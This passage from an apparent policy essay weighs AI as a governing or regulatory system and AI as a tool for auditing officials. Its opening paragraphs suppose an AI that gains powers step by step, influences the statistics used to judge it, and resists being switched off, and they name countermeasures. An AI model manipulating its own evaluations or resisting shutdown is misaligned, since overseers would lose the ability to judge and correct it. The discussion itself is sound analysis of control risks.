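Rost's best reply is that such limits may not last. If the system did its first job better than any human institution, legislators would have good reason to give it another job, and then another. Each extension could be lawful and sensible, as the extensions of Roman generals' commands often were. The system might also be able to influence the statistics people use to judge it. And a legal right to switch it off means little if the system can resist, or if hospitals and power stations can't operate without it.

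Rost says this problem also applies to present systems wherever AI improves faster than the tools for understanding it. But the argument is much stronger for a superintelligent ruler than for a regulator using AI to sort incident reports. An overseer can reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of the AI's decisions without its help, and by keeping enough trained staff to work without the AI for a while.

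### How AI could help people hold officials to account

AI could also make officials easier to control. Caputo notes that an algorithm is often easier to explain and correct than a human decision-maker. Investigators can check whether a benefits office's software treats one group unfairly by running the same case through it twice, changing only the applicant's group. If they find a fault, they can fix it in every office at once. An official may not know why he treated two people differently, and retraining thousands of officials takes years. These advantages exist only if someone outside the office can test the software.

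Inspection could also become much cheaper. An inspector could use AI to examine every search of an intelligence database and flag the suspicious ones for a person to review. This would help most where oversight can't rely on complaints, such as when surveillance is secret or a regulator has been captured.

AI might let an auditor check a company without seeing many of its secrets. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the auditor could question an AI system that reads the company's confidential records but can't reveal them. The auditor and the company would both have to trust the system, so outsiders would need to test it for leaks and false answers.

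AI could also help citizens challenge official decisions. Someone who loses a benefit or a licence often can't afford a lawyer, and AI could explain the decision, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal. Agencies would receive many more appeals, some containing mistakes. An agency could use AI to reject appeals as quickly as they arrived, so citizens would gain little unless an independent tribunal had the time and power to overturn the agency's decisions.

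The software that lets a president search employees' emails for disloyalty could also let a legislature search them for illegal orders. But an agency can refuse to hand over its emails, and classification can keep them from most legislators. For AI to strengthen oversight, legislatures, courts and independent inspectors need their own AI and a legal right to see the records.
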